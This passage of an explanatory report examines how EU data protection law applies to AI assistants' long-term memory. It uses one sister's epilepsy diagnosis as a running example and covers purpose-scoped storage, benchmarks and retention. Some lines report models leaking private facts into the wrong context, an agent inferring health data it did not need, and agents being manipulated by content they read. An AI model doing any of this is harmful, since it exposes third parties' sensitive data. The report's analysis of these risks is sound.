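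Agents also add information that nobody supplied for any purpose. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent suggests a run, the user declines, and the agent may have learned something about the user's physical state. An agent that often reads messages aloud can infer something about the user's eyesight. The paper argues that the link between collection and purpose weakens as memory accumulates, and that current data protection frameworks are poorly equipped to deal with this. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar difficulty in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address the original purpose for which personal data were collected, but an agent that keeps learning after release may not have a single original purpose.

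The argument against broad purposes is the stronger one if the provider's only stated purpose is "helping the user". It is weaker against a provider that states its purposes by type of task, such as planning travel or managing email, and treats a move from one type to another as a new purpose. This is probably specific enough for preferences that Maria saved deliberately. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber, an in-house lawyer, similarly recommends defining which data an agent may use and which outside services it may call before deploying it. She warns that an agent that goes beyond its stated purposes can change the lawful basis for the processing and create new duties to inform people.

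A list like this is less useful to Ana because she never sees it. Even if it is well drafted, she can't use it to find out where her diagnosis may appear.

### Ana's epilepsy on a later trip, with an insurer and in advertising

Suppose the provider's stated purpose is "to plan your trips", and suppose, generously, that it could lawfully record Ana's epilepsy for that purpose.

If Ana is also coming to Porto, the assistant may use the fact about her health again, because the purpose is the same, both sisters could expect the reuse, and it helps the assistant choose a better hotel. If Maria is going to a trade fair in Berlin by herself, the purpose is still to plan a trip, so purpose limitation may not prevent the assistant from retrieving the fact. Data minimisation does, because Ana's health has no bearing on where Maria should stay. A system that checked only the label "travel" would not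 detect that the fact is irrelevant to the Berlin trip.

If Maria asks what travel insurance the two of them need for Porto, the question is closely linked to the trip. The agent could reasonably answer that policies often have conditions about existing illnesses and that Ana should check them. Filling in the insurer's form is riskier. Once the agent has sent the diagnosis to the insurer, Ana may face a higher premium or a refusal, and she cannot take the information back. But if the agent leaves the diagnosis out, she might lose her cover. The agent should therefore stop and have Maria ask Ana, which also gives Ana the choice she would have by law if the provider had asked for her consent.

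Now suppose Maria applies for life insurance, and the form includes a question about illnesses in the family. An agent that fills in "sister: epilepsy" from memory is using Ana's health data to assess Maria's risk, for a product unrelated to travel. Maria may choose to give the answer herself if she knows it, but the provider cannot supply it automatically based on a remark about hotels.

Advertising is an easier case. The service Christakis described, which uses stored memories to select ads by default, would have to show a link between the user's original request and the advertiser's wish to sell something. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. A remark about a relative's illness is more private than most of what people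 post on a social network. If advertisements for seizure alarms appeared on Maria's screen at work, her colleagues might draw conclusions about her or Ana.

Even if Ana had been open about her condition, that would not help the provider much. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, was already suing Meta over personalised advertising when he mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. Advocate General Rantos (2024), in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, concluded that such a statement might make the information public but did not by itself permit its use for personalised advertising. That October, the Court also held that data minimisation prevents a social network from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, without any limit on time or type of data. An assistant's entire long-term memory would be a similar collection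 of data.

Some advertisements are harder to separate from help. Suppose Maria asks about Porto, and a hotel there has paid to appear first for travellers whose profiles include "prefers hotels near hospitals". Ranking the hotel first for her uses her profile for a new and sensitive purpose, even if she likes the hotel and the provider says it is still planning her trip. The provider could show her a paid listing for Porto based on her question alone. It needs her profile only to sell the hotel access to people with a likely medical need.

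### One agent for employees and customers

The same problem can arise within a single organisation. Suppose Ana works for a hotel chain that uses one agent for both human resources (HR) and customer support. She tells the agent that she has epilepsy and asks not to work nights. Unlike the travel assistant's provider, her employer can probably record this lawfully, because Article 9 has an exception for processing necessary to carry out duties under employment law.

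A month later Ana stays at one of the chain's hotels and contacts support about a double charge. If the agent finds her by name and retrieves the HR memory, a colleague in the support team may learn her diagnosis. Refunding a guest is unrelated to arranging an employee's shifts, Ana would not expect her HR information to be used for it, and the employment exception does not cover customer service. A consent form would not easily solve this, since an employee is rarely free to refuse.

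Information may sometimes move in the opposite direction. If a guest complains that the receptionist seemed confused at check-in, the complaint is relevant to managing staff, and the employer can have good reason to pass it to HR because it may need to find out who was on duty. That reason does not allow the agent to combine the complaint with Ana's medical information and write "possible seizure at work" in her record. The new entry would be a guess about her health that could affect her job.

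Webber suggests limiting a support agent to contact details and recent transactions related to the request. She also asks whether an agent that handles purchasing needs entire litigation files or only a risk score for each supplier. By the same reasoning, the software that schedules Ana's shifts should receive "no night shifts" but not the reason. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Spain's AEPD expects companies to separate an agent's memory by processing activity and by user.

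### Training models on what agents have read

A provider that wants to train models on conversations has a better argument than an advertiser. It can say that training improves the service Maria uses, much as Digi's tests protected the service its customers had paid for. But Digi was fixing errors for the same customers whose data it copied, and it could have deleted the copy afterward. Training produces a product for everyone, and removing one person's information from a finished model is much harder than deleting a database. Maria might expect some training if the provider told her about it clearly, but Ana would not, and her data are health data. Removing names and medical details before training would count as a safeguard. Without a step like that, training on the fact that Ana has epilepsy would probably fail the test.

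Providers often base training on their legitimate interests, but Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law on this is in dispute. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that would settle part of the dispute by adding an article to the GDPR. The article would let a controller rely on legitimate interests, without asking for consent, to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Because the article covers operating a system, providers might also invoke it for agent memory. It would give them a lawful basis, but a compatible purpose is a separate requirement. The article is not yet law, and Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

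Ireland's Data Protection Commission has said that training AI models on private communications extracted through agents or similar personalised tools "is not compliant with the GDPR". The regulator is the lead EU authority for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it described such training as a serious intrusion for users and non-users alike. Several companies had planned to train models on data from email or direct messages that users connected to these tools. After what the regulator calls extensive engagement, they committed not to train on private communications.

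Several companies also committed not to train on special categories of data, such as health data. The regulator's position is less absolute, since it told companies that they may not use these data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Its discussions with them continue.

The commitments leave a good deal open:

- The regulator did not name the companies, so Maria cannot tell whether her provider is one of them. According to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, the pledge applies to Europe.
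- They cover training only. A company could keep its promise and still store facts from someone's email in an agent's memory, or use them to personalise answers or advertising. Whether it may do so depends on the ordinary compatibility test.
- The statement gives email and direct messaging as its examples of private communications. Maria typed her sentence about Ana directly into the assistant, so the commitment on private messages may not cover it. The one on special categories should, if her provider made it.
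- The statement announces no fine or formal decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI, describes this supervision as voluntary engagement, distinct from formal inquiries. The regulator says that it will work to ensure the companies keep their word and will take further action where necessary.

For people who have never used an agent, the promise on private messages is more useful than a setting. If Ana emails her sister Maria about a change in her medication and Maria's agent reads the email, a company that keeps the promise will not train on it, whether or not Ana knows the agent exists. The statement also reminds people of their right to opt out of model training and encourages users to learn how each company's opt-out works, but Ana has no account in which to opt out. She could write to the provider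 to object, but first she would have to find out which assistant Maria uses.

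## How software can tie a memory to its purpose

Suppose the provider of Maria's assistant may use Ana's epilepsy to choose a hotel in Porto, but not to fill in Maria's application for life insurance. An ordinary memory search selects facts only by their similarity to the query, and Ana's epilepsy is probably the closest match to an insurer's question about illnesses in the family. The provider therefore has to build the limit into the software. It can restrict what the software stores together, what it reads for a given task and what it sends to other companies, or it can rely on the language model to judge what is suitable.

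### Separate stores

The simplest restriction is to keep memories for different tasks and users in separate stores. An agent that fills in insurance forms can open only the insurance store, so it can't reveal a diagnosis kept in the travel store, even if the model makes a mistake or a malicious email manipulates it. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University, recommends such "purpose-scoped namespaces" in an article for the IAPP.

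*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how much separation helps, using 265 workplace scenarios in which colleagues share an AI system. In one design, a single agent saw everyone's information. In another, each employee had an agent that saw only that employee's information and had to ask the other agents for the rest. With separate agents, the share of unsuitable facts that the agents used or passed on fell from 36.8% to 19.0%, averaged over eight models. But the agents also missed more of the facts they needed. With Claude Fable 5.1, the share of necessary facts gathered fell from 98.7% to 67.5%.

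In a further test with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding a shared memory to the separate agents recovered part of that loss but exposed more information to the wrong colleagues. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the facts that a colleague should not have seen reached that colleague, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. With a shared memory alongside the private ones, the range was 35.6% to 50.0%.

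Some memories also belong in more than one store. Ana's epilepsy is both a health fact and a travel fact, and a provider that files it twice has two copies to delete. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker form of separation, which put all memories in one prompt but grouped them under headings such as health, finance and schedule. Across seven models, the best version reduced leaks between areas of life by 8.8 percentage points on average. It worked poorly for memories that spanned two areas or were filed under the wrong heading. The headings also can't prevent the model from using a memory in the wrong area, because every memory is still in the prompt.

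### Labels on each memory

Software can keep all memories in one store and label each with the purposes it may serve. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie proposes labelling every memory with a purpose and an expiry period, such as "trip planning" and 30 days. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes finer labels that give each claim a kind, an authority and a scope. The search it describes returns a claim only if all three fit the request.

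A labelled read for Maria's assistant might look like this:

```
record = {
  text:     "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy",
  owner:    "maria",
  purposes: {"plan_trip"},
  expires:  30 days after storage
}

function read(query, user, purpose):
    allowed = []
    for m in store:
        if m.owner == user
           and purpose in m.purposes
           and now < m.expires:
            add m to allowed
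    return the 10 memories in allowed most similar to query
```

When Maria asks for a hotel in Porto for herself and Ana, the software calls `read` with the purpose `plan_trip`. That purpose is in the record's list, so the model receives the fact. When she starts the life insurance application, the purpose is `apply_for_insurance`, which is not in the list, so the software skips the record however well it matches the question. The model then has to leave the answer blank or ask Maria.

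The software checks purpose before it searches by similarity. Otherwise, it might pick the ten most similar memories, remove them all as forbidden, and return nothing, even though permitted memories ranked just below them.

The `purpose` argument is the weak point. If the agent supplies it, the agent can declare `plan_trip` while filling in an insurance form and get the diagnosis. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a memory system should treat every agent as untrusted, because an agent told to finish a task will use whatever helps and can be manipulated by the content it reads. Software outside the agent could set the purpose when a task begins, for instance from the app Maria opened. In an open-ended chat, though, she may ask about a hotel and travel insurance in the same sentence, and then a model usually has to classify the request. Navaie's article for the IAPP suggests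 a "goal-change gate" for such moments. The software detects that the agent is about to widen its task, then blocks the change, asks for consent or refers it to a person.

### The label on a summary

Agents constantly rewrite their memories, and every new text needs a label too. Suppose the store holds two facts:

- "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy", for trips only
- "Maria wants life insurance to cover her mortgage", for insurance and budgeting

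The model condenses them into "Maria travels with her sister Ana, who has epilepsy, and wants life insurance to cover her mortgage."

One option is to take the union, which allows any purpose that at least one source allows. The summary may then serve trips, insurance and budgeting, so the agent filling in the life insurance form can read about Ana's epilepsy, even though nobody decided to allow that. *SAFE-Mem* uses the term "authority laundering" for a similar security problem, in which a memory gains an authority that its source never had. A union also breaks the rule that processing a memory should not widen the set of users and tasks that may draw on it, which Ding and colleagues call "scope non-expansion".

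The other option is the intersection, which allows only the purposes that all the sources allow. Here there are none, so no task may read the summary. The more memories a summary combines, the fewer purposes it tends to allow. If an assistant has five purposes and each memory allows three of them at random, a summary of two memories allows 1.8 purposes on average and a summary of ten allows 0.03. The decline would be slower with real memories, since related facts, such as those about travel, tend to come up together, but adding a memory to a summary can never add an allowed purpose.

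The software also can't determine which parts of a prompt influenced the model's output. "Prefers hotels near hospitals" doesn't mention epilepsy, but it came from a summary that did. A cautious system therefore has to combine the labels of everything in the prompt, including recent messages. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a similar rule for trust. Anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session counts as untrusted. A merged entry takes the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts, and keeps all their sources.

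Of the two options, only the intersection lets the provider keep its promise to limit purposes, so the practical answer is to merge fewer memories. *AgentKernel* (2026) tracks labels for each memory separately, so that one sensitive item doesn't restrict a whole session. A provider could also let the model summarise travel memories only with other travel memories. The summary would then keep their label, but the assistant would miss connections between topics.

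*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead limits what the agent may keep. A small model reads only the user's request and proposes which results the request calls for. A conventional program turns the proposal into fixed rules about what the agent may inspect and store. If someone asks "Do I have a meeting reminder?", the agent may read a notification with a name, an address and a phone number, but the software stores only yes or no. In 1,200 test cases, the system finished the task within its privacy limits 83.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the best of the other methods with strong privacy. For Maria's first trip, this approach might keep the hotel and the dates but no diagnosis. She would then have to repeat for Porto that she has epilepsy, which memory is supposed to make unnecessary.

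### Checks on outgoing calls

A label has no effect once the model has read the memory. For the Porto trip, the model rightly has Ana's diagnosis in its prompt, but the model could still copy the diagnosis into the booking. Navaie therefore proposes a check on every tool call, which is a request the agent sends to another program. The software tests whether the use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether each field is necessary, whether the destination is in a permitted region, and whether any transfer abroad has a valid legal basis.

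His sample rule for sending trip data to a hotel's booking system allows the city, dates and room type, removes a passport number, and accepts only destinations in the EU. The software blocks the call if it contains any other field or if no rule exists for it. For example, it would block the call if Maria's agent added a field called `medical_condition`.

This rule checks the names of fields, not their contents. If the provider also allowed a box for special requests, so that guests could ask for a cot, the agent could write "my sister has epilepsy" in it and the check would pass. The software also doesn't assess compatibility in the legal sense. A person did that when writing the rule, and an agent that discovers a new booking site can't use it until someone writes a rule for that site. Navaie acknowledges that the checks add delay and can block legitimate work or miss violations. He recommends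 first running them in "shadow mode", in which the software records its decisions without enforcing them.

A check on outgoing data also misses misuse inside the system. In Navaie's example for the IAPP, a user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent notices that an attached hospital note mentions diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with later sorting. The label sends no data out, but the agent has inferred and stored health information that it did not need to schedule the appointment.

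### Contextual integrity

Most tests of whether models share memories appropriately are based on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting where someone shared the information. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), these norms depend on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves.

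Under the theory, a purpose label leaves out who sends the information and on what terms. Ana might declare her epilepsy to a travel insurer, or Maria's assistant might declare it to the same insurer for the same policy. The information, subject, recipient and purpose are the same in both cases. The sender and the terms differ, because Ana told Maria in confidence and did not ask her to tell an insurer. A system that checks only purposes would treat the two flows alike.

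### Tests of disclosure in the wrong context

To turn the theory into a test, researchers have to decide which disclosures are wrong, and people disagree about that. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, had GPT-5 judge each case from three standpoints on privacy, ranging from distrustful to unconcerned, and kept only the cases where all three agreed. Their results therefore cover only clear violations.

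The test used ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal attributes each, such as a salary or a diagnosis. Each model received all of a person's attributes and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease or applying for a loan. An attribute counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once where it didn't belong, across five attempts at each task.

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure was 25.1%. Repetition alone explains much of this increase. If each message has a chance *p* of revealing a fact, the chance of at least one leak in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per message, a fact has a 64% chance of leaking within 50 messages.

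Later tests cover newer models and other failures. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories from one area of life distort answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%, but this describes hard cases rather than everyday use, because an automated search selected questions that made models fail. Goel and colleagues compared five memory systems on 729 writing tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna for all of them.

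| Test | What counts as a failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories, by Mireshghallah and colleagues | The model reveals an attribute at least once where it doesn't belong | 14.8% (GPT-4o) | 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B) |
| PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues | An irrelevant memory distorts at least one of three answers | 4% (GPT-5.2) | 91% (Qwen3-235B, thinking version) |
| PiSAs, by Gupta and colleagues, single agent | The agent picks out an unsuitable fact in at least one of three runs | 19.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | 49.5% (Kimi-K2.5) |
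| HEAMS, by Goel and colleagues | A message reveals at least one detail it shouldn't | 57.6% (MilaMem) | 71.7% (HippoRAG) |

The rows measure different things, so scores from different rows can't be used to rank models. They also differ on how often irrelevant facts affect what a model writes. In PersistBench, memories unrelated to the question often distorted the answers, though the researchers had searched for questions with that effect. In the single-agent tests by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to relevant facts, such as the medical reason for an absence. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with details close to the task. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial information the office needed, but also some it didn't need.

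The memory "Book near a hospital, because Ana has epilepsy" also attaches a private detail to a fact the agent needs. The provider could store the need and the reason as two memories and give the reason a narrower label. Gupta and colleagues found that supplying a cleaned version of each fact, with a note marking what was private, substantially reduced violations. They caution that this method assumes someone already knows which details are private, which is the judgement the models get wrong.

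Less precise remedies make the assistant less useful. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that stricter privacy instructions led GPT-5 to leave out necessary facts as well. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant only memories very similar to the question, leaks between areas of life fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

The problem also occurs in a commercial product. In a proof of concept, *FORGETMENOT* found that Gemini disclosed remembered attributes to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

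### What a store can enforce

Whichever model the agent uses, ordinary code can guarantee that a memory labelled for trips never reaches a task with a different declared purpose, that a summary never has a broader label than its sources, and that an unlisted field never leaves the system. But code can't establish that the label was right, that Maria's request really was about a trip, or that Ana wouldn't mind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantees in *Purpose IR* have the same limit, because a system that misreads the user's purpose will reliably enforce the wrong rules.

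A check in the memory system isn't necessarily a rule of this kind. Goel and colleagues added a filter to MilaMem, their prototype memory system, in which a language model reads each retrieved memory and withholds sensitive information unless the task clearly needs it. The share of messages with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. That is a good trade, but almost a third of the messages still leaked something. The filter also releases or withholds whole entries, so if a summary mixes travel details with a diagnosis, it can't pass on the travel details alone.

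A provider's updates can also change a model's judgement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness, even on harmless data, can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, so that it mentions, for example, an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* found that the models that follow stored preferences most closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. A provider that relies on the model to keep Ana's diagnosis off an insurance form would have to retest the model after every update, whereas the purpose check in `read` would work as before.

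## How long memories may be kept, and what current products do

Navaie's purpose labels also carry an expiry date, but a search that skips expired records leaves their text in the store. The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), applies to the store itself, so a controller must delete or anonymize the data once its purposes no longer require them to be identifiable.

The GDPR sets no concrete time limit, as heise online's *ECJ* notes, so the controller must set one. Under Recital 39, the controller should set deadlines for erasing or reviewing data. Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell people how long their data will be kept or, if it can't, how that period will be determined. California bars a business from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed, and China's data protection law has a similar rule. Loomba and Leong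 (2026) observe in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memories are typically kept in searchable storage that may resemble a conventional customer database, with the same retention and deletion duties.

### A purpose with no end date

The purpose "to personalise your experience" has no end date, unlike "to plan your Lisbon trip", which ends when Maria and Ana fly home. A provider could therefore argue that it may keep everything until Maria closes her account, because any detail might help one day and "while you have an account" is at least a criterion that users understand.

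This argument doesn't justify keeping every record, because personalisation may continue for decades without the assistant needing all of them for that long. Similarly, Digi should have deleted the test copy once it had run its tests and corrected the errors, even though it continued to serve its subscribers.

A provider can set a retention period by checking its logs for how old memories usually are when they improve an answer. If 97% of the useful travel facts were less than a year old, the provider would struggle to show that it needs to keep travel facts for five years. Old memories are also more likely to be wrong, and the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The assistant should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi, though it might reasonably remember that the user once lived there.

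The closest ruling is *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), the October 2024 judgment against unlimited use of personal data for targeted advertising. The operative part, on EUR-Lex, covers data from the user or third parties, collected on or off the platform. According to Pinsent Masons, the Court also required controllers to keep data no longer than necessary for the specific purposes, and called unlimited storage for targeted advertising "a disproportionate interference" with users' rights. Hunton Andrews Kurth adds that the Court found such storage incompatible with the storage limitation rules.

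An assistant's provider must also limit how long it keeps memories, because the necessity test applies to every purpose. A longer period may be justified, since a memory helps the person it came from, whereas Meta stored the data to sell advertising. But some providers also use memories for advertising. Microsoft says that personalised ads in its consumer Copilot may draw on chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data that the user has chosen to share. Even a user who agrees to this is entitled to a time limit, since storage limitation applies whatever the lawful basis. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* reads the judgment as requiring platforms funded by advertising to review their storage periods continuously.

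### Whether reuse restarts the clock

Suppose the provider deletes a memory after 30 days without use, and each retrieval restarts the count. If retrievals come at random, every *g* days on average, the memory lasts an average of *g*(e^(30/*g*) − 1) days. That is about 52 days with one retrieval every 30 days, 191 days with one every ten days, and five and a half years with one every five days.

Retrieving a memory is weak evidence that anyone needs it. The software fetches the closest matches to a query whether or not they help, so a question about Maria's own doctor could extend how long the agent keeps Ana's diagnosis. The GDPR lets a provider keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires it, and the date of the last search doesn't show whether it still does. A second trip with Ana creates a new need, so the provider could reasonably move the deadline to the end of that trip.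 The provider should record the reason for the extension and set a maximum period that further use can't extend.

Rewriting a memory can also extend how long it is kept. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a version of memory that continually updates a broad summary of the user. If each summary's retention period began on the day the software wrote it, an old fact could pass from one summary to the next and never expire.

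*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a model that saw only the last five messages of a conversation. The user's location, mentioned in the first message, still influenced the eighth because the fourth had carried it forward. Ohrimenko therefore treats a message as dependent on everything in the prompt that produced it, and on everything the earlier messages depended on. The paper applies this rule to deletion requests, but it works equally well for expiry dates.

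The GDPR doesn't require a summary to be deleted with its source, and a summary may serve a purpose that outlasts the original message. But the provider must be able to justify keeping the summary after the source is gone. That is probably possible for "Likes small museums", but rephrasing a sentence about Ana's epilepsy doesn't make it more necessary to keep. The safer default is to delete a derived memory at the earliest deadline for any of the information behind it, unless someone can give a reason to keep it longer.

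### What the products do

The table below gives the companies' own descriptions of their products, dated 2026. The ChatGPT information comes from OpenAI's memory page and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Claude column uses Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *How long do you store my data?*, and the Gemini column uses Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying answers. The Copilot columns use Microsoft's help pages. The defaults for ChatGPT and Gemini come from *FORGETMENOT*.

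| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot, personal account | Microsoft 365 Copilot, work account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Memory: 29 October. Chats: 18 November. Default: 2026 | Memory: 31 August. Chats and exceptions: 10 July | 13 and 26 October. Default: 2026 | New app: 10 September. Older app: 15 August | 14 May (preview) |
| What memory stores | Saved details, and context from chats, files and connected apps | Topics such as work, people, places and preferences | Insights from chats, a summary and the user's instructions | Key details, goals and preferences | Saved memories, details inferred from chats, and instructions |
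| Default | On | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | On | On where available (older app) | On |
| Retention period | Chats: until the user deletes them. Saved memories: no period given | Chats: as long as "reasonably necessary". Memories can outlast them | Chats: 18 months, or 3, 36 or no limit. Instructions: until the user deletes them | Chats: 18 months (older app). Saved memories: no period given | Saved memories: until the user deletes them |
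| What deleting a chat removes | The chat, within 30 days, but not necessarily a saved memory | The chat, within 30 days, but not its memories | The chat, and personalisation based on it | The chat, from the history | Inferred details within 7 days, once all their source chats are gone, but not saved memories |
| What deleting a memory removes | The memory, but not mentions in past chats | The chosen topic, or everything after a reset | The chosen detail in the summary | The chosen memory, or all of them | The chosen memory |
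| Stated exceptions | De-identified chats, and security or legal duties. Logs of deleted memories: up to 30 days | De-identified training data: up to 5 years if the user allows training. Flagged chats: 2 years. Their safety scores: 7 years. Feedback: 5 years | Chats seen by human reviewers: up to 3 years. Some security, fraud and financial records: longer | No opt-out from human review of suspected violations (older app) | Employers' retention policies don't reach memories |

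The legal exceptions can include a court order to preserve chats. A short retention period for chats often doesn't limit how long memories are kept, which matters more for storage limitation. Claude's older memory feature removed deleted conversations from its summary of the user, which shows that a product can delete memories along with their chats. In the new feature, related memory entries remain when a conversation expires or the user deletes it, although the user can delete each entry separately. Anthropic also says that it retains memory in line with its chat retention policies, but this is hard to apply to an entry whose chat no longer exists.

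Microsoft explains that when an employer's administrator sets Copilot chats to delete after three months, users' memories are not deleted with them. Administrators have no setting for memory retention, but they can find and delete memories with separate search tools. If the employer is the controller, it has to enforce a retention period that the software doesn't apply automatically.

Gemini's 18-month default is the clearest automatic limit in the table, though users can remove it. A user's choice is good evidence of what that user wants, but Maria can't choose unlimited storage for Ana. Google says its Memory feature relies on consent under EU and UK law, so leaving a default in place doesn't count as consent there. If a user withdraws consent, the provider needs another reason to keep the insights it drew from the chats.

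Turning off a memory setting does not always delete what was stored. In the older consumer Copilot app, according to Microsoft, turning off personalisation made Copilot forget its memories. In the new app, turning off saved memories leaves existing ones in place until the user deletes them. In ChatGPT, turning off one setting schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but leaves the chats and saved memories in place. Removing a saved memory completely requires deleting the memory, the chat where it first appeared, and any copies in files or connected apps.

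Ana's diagnosis might never enter some of these memories. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as the user's health. A user can turn these topics on, and turning them off again removes the ones already saved, but Ana has no such setting. The older Copilot app avoids using health information for personalisation, except in a separate health feature. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats.

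### Decay is not deletion

Many memory systems "forget" by ranking old memories lower. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's curve for human forgetting, e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the memory was last reinforced and λ sets how fast it fades. The software combines this value with other signals, such as how often it has used the memory.

In a simple version, the score is similarity multiplied by decay, with λ at 0.05 per day. After 30 days, the memory of Ana's epilepsy has a decay factor of 0.22. An insurer's question about illnesses in the family matches it with a similarity of 0.9, for a final score of 0.20. A note about museums that Maria wrote today has no decay but a similarity of only 0.15, so the supposedly forgotten diagnosis ranks above it. If the store holds eight memories and the software always fetches ten, the diagnosis reaches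 the model however low its score.

Decay can make an assistant more useful, since a recent preference is usually a better guide than an old one. It does not help the provider meet the storage limitation principle, because the provider still holds the text, which an employee could read, a thief could copy and Ana could demand to see. Ding and colleagues title their discussion of forgetting "deletion as a retrieval edit, not an erasure". Similarly, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references, but OpenAI states that the source remains.

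Gu and colleagues do delete memories with low scores, and they provide a separate mechanism for deletions that users request or the law requires. With the numbers above, deleting everything whose decay factor falls below 0.05 would remove a memory about 60 days after its last use. But each use resets *t*, so a memory in regular use could be kept indefinitely. This rule therefore also needs a fixed maximum retention period.

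### A workable schedule

A provider could start by setting a retention period for each type of memory. The figures below are one reasonable choice for a travel assistant, though its usage logs might justify others.

| Type of memory | When the software deletes it |
|---|---|
| Raw message | 30 days after the session, unless the user chooses to keep the chat |
| Health or other sensitive fact | When the task it serves ends |
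| Session summary | After 12 months |
| Preference the agent inferred | After 6 months, unless the user confirms it |
| Detail about themselves that users asked the agent to remember | When they delete it, with a yearly question about whether to keep it |
| Login or permission | When the task ends |
| Embedding | Together with its text |

The retention schedule should cover logins because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

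Every three months, the software would also look for unused memories and delete those with no remaining purpose, even if their retention period has not ended. A memory should count as unused if it hasn't contributed to an answer, which is harder to record than whether it was retrieved. ChatGPT can show users some of the chats, memories and files behind a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not include every factor. A provider would have to rely on a similarly approximate record.

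For derived memories, the deadline should belong to the information and not to any one copy. When Maria mentions the epilepsy, the software gives that statement a deadline and links to it every memory that a model writes with the statement in view. Each copy then expires on the earlier of two dates:

expiry = min(end of the period for its type, earliest deadline of the statements behind it)

A copy can be deleted early without deleting the others, but no copy can be kept longer than the statement. Any change to the deadline applies to every copy.

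Suppose Maria writes her message on 1 April and is due back from Lisbon on 12 May. On 8 April, she says that Ana is also coming to Porto for a weekend ending on 14 June. If, as before, the provider may lawfully record the diagnosis for these trips, the deadline for deleting the statement moves from 12 May to 14 June, because Maria has given a new reason to keep it.

| Maria's item | Deleted on | Reason |
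|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 May | Its own 30 days are up, and the fact is enough to finish the planning |
| Fact: "Maria's sister Ana has epilepsy" | 14 June | The last trip that needs it is over |
| Session summary | 14 June | It would have 12 months, but it contains the diagnosis |
| Profile: "Prefers hotels near hospitals" | 14 June | It would have 6 months, but the agent inferred it from the summary |
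| Embeddings | 1 May and 14 June | Each goes with its text |

Deleting the whole summary also deletes the harmless record that Maria went to Lisbon. To keep that record, the software can remove the sentence about Ana from a copy of the message and write a second summary from that copy before 1 May. It can also ask Maria whether she herself prefers hotels near hospitals. If she says yes, her answer is a new statement about her, with its own deadline.

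A drawback of the schedule is that Maria will have to mention Ana's epilepsy again if the sisters go to Rome in September, even though the condition is often lifelong. That would be a poor result for a nut allergy of her own that she had asked the assistant to remember, and the schedule lets her keep that memory. But Ana never asked anyone to store her diagnosis, and Maria can repeat it in one sentence. By then, she may also know whether it is still correct.

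## What the right to erasure requires of a memory system

A retention schedule deletes memories on dates the provider has chosen. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand deletion sooner. Suppose Maria writes to the provider on 20 May, after Lisbon but before Porto, and asks it to delete everything about her sister Ana's health. Ana, who has just learned from Maria that the assistant remembers her epilepsy, sends a similar request the same day.

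### Grounds, exceptions and deadlines

Article 17, subtitled "right to be forgotten", gives a person the right to have data deleted only if at least one of six grounds applies.

| Ground | Maria | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose no longer requires the data | Yes, if she doesn't want the assistant to use them again | Yes, after the last trip at the latest |
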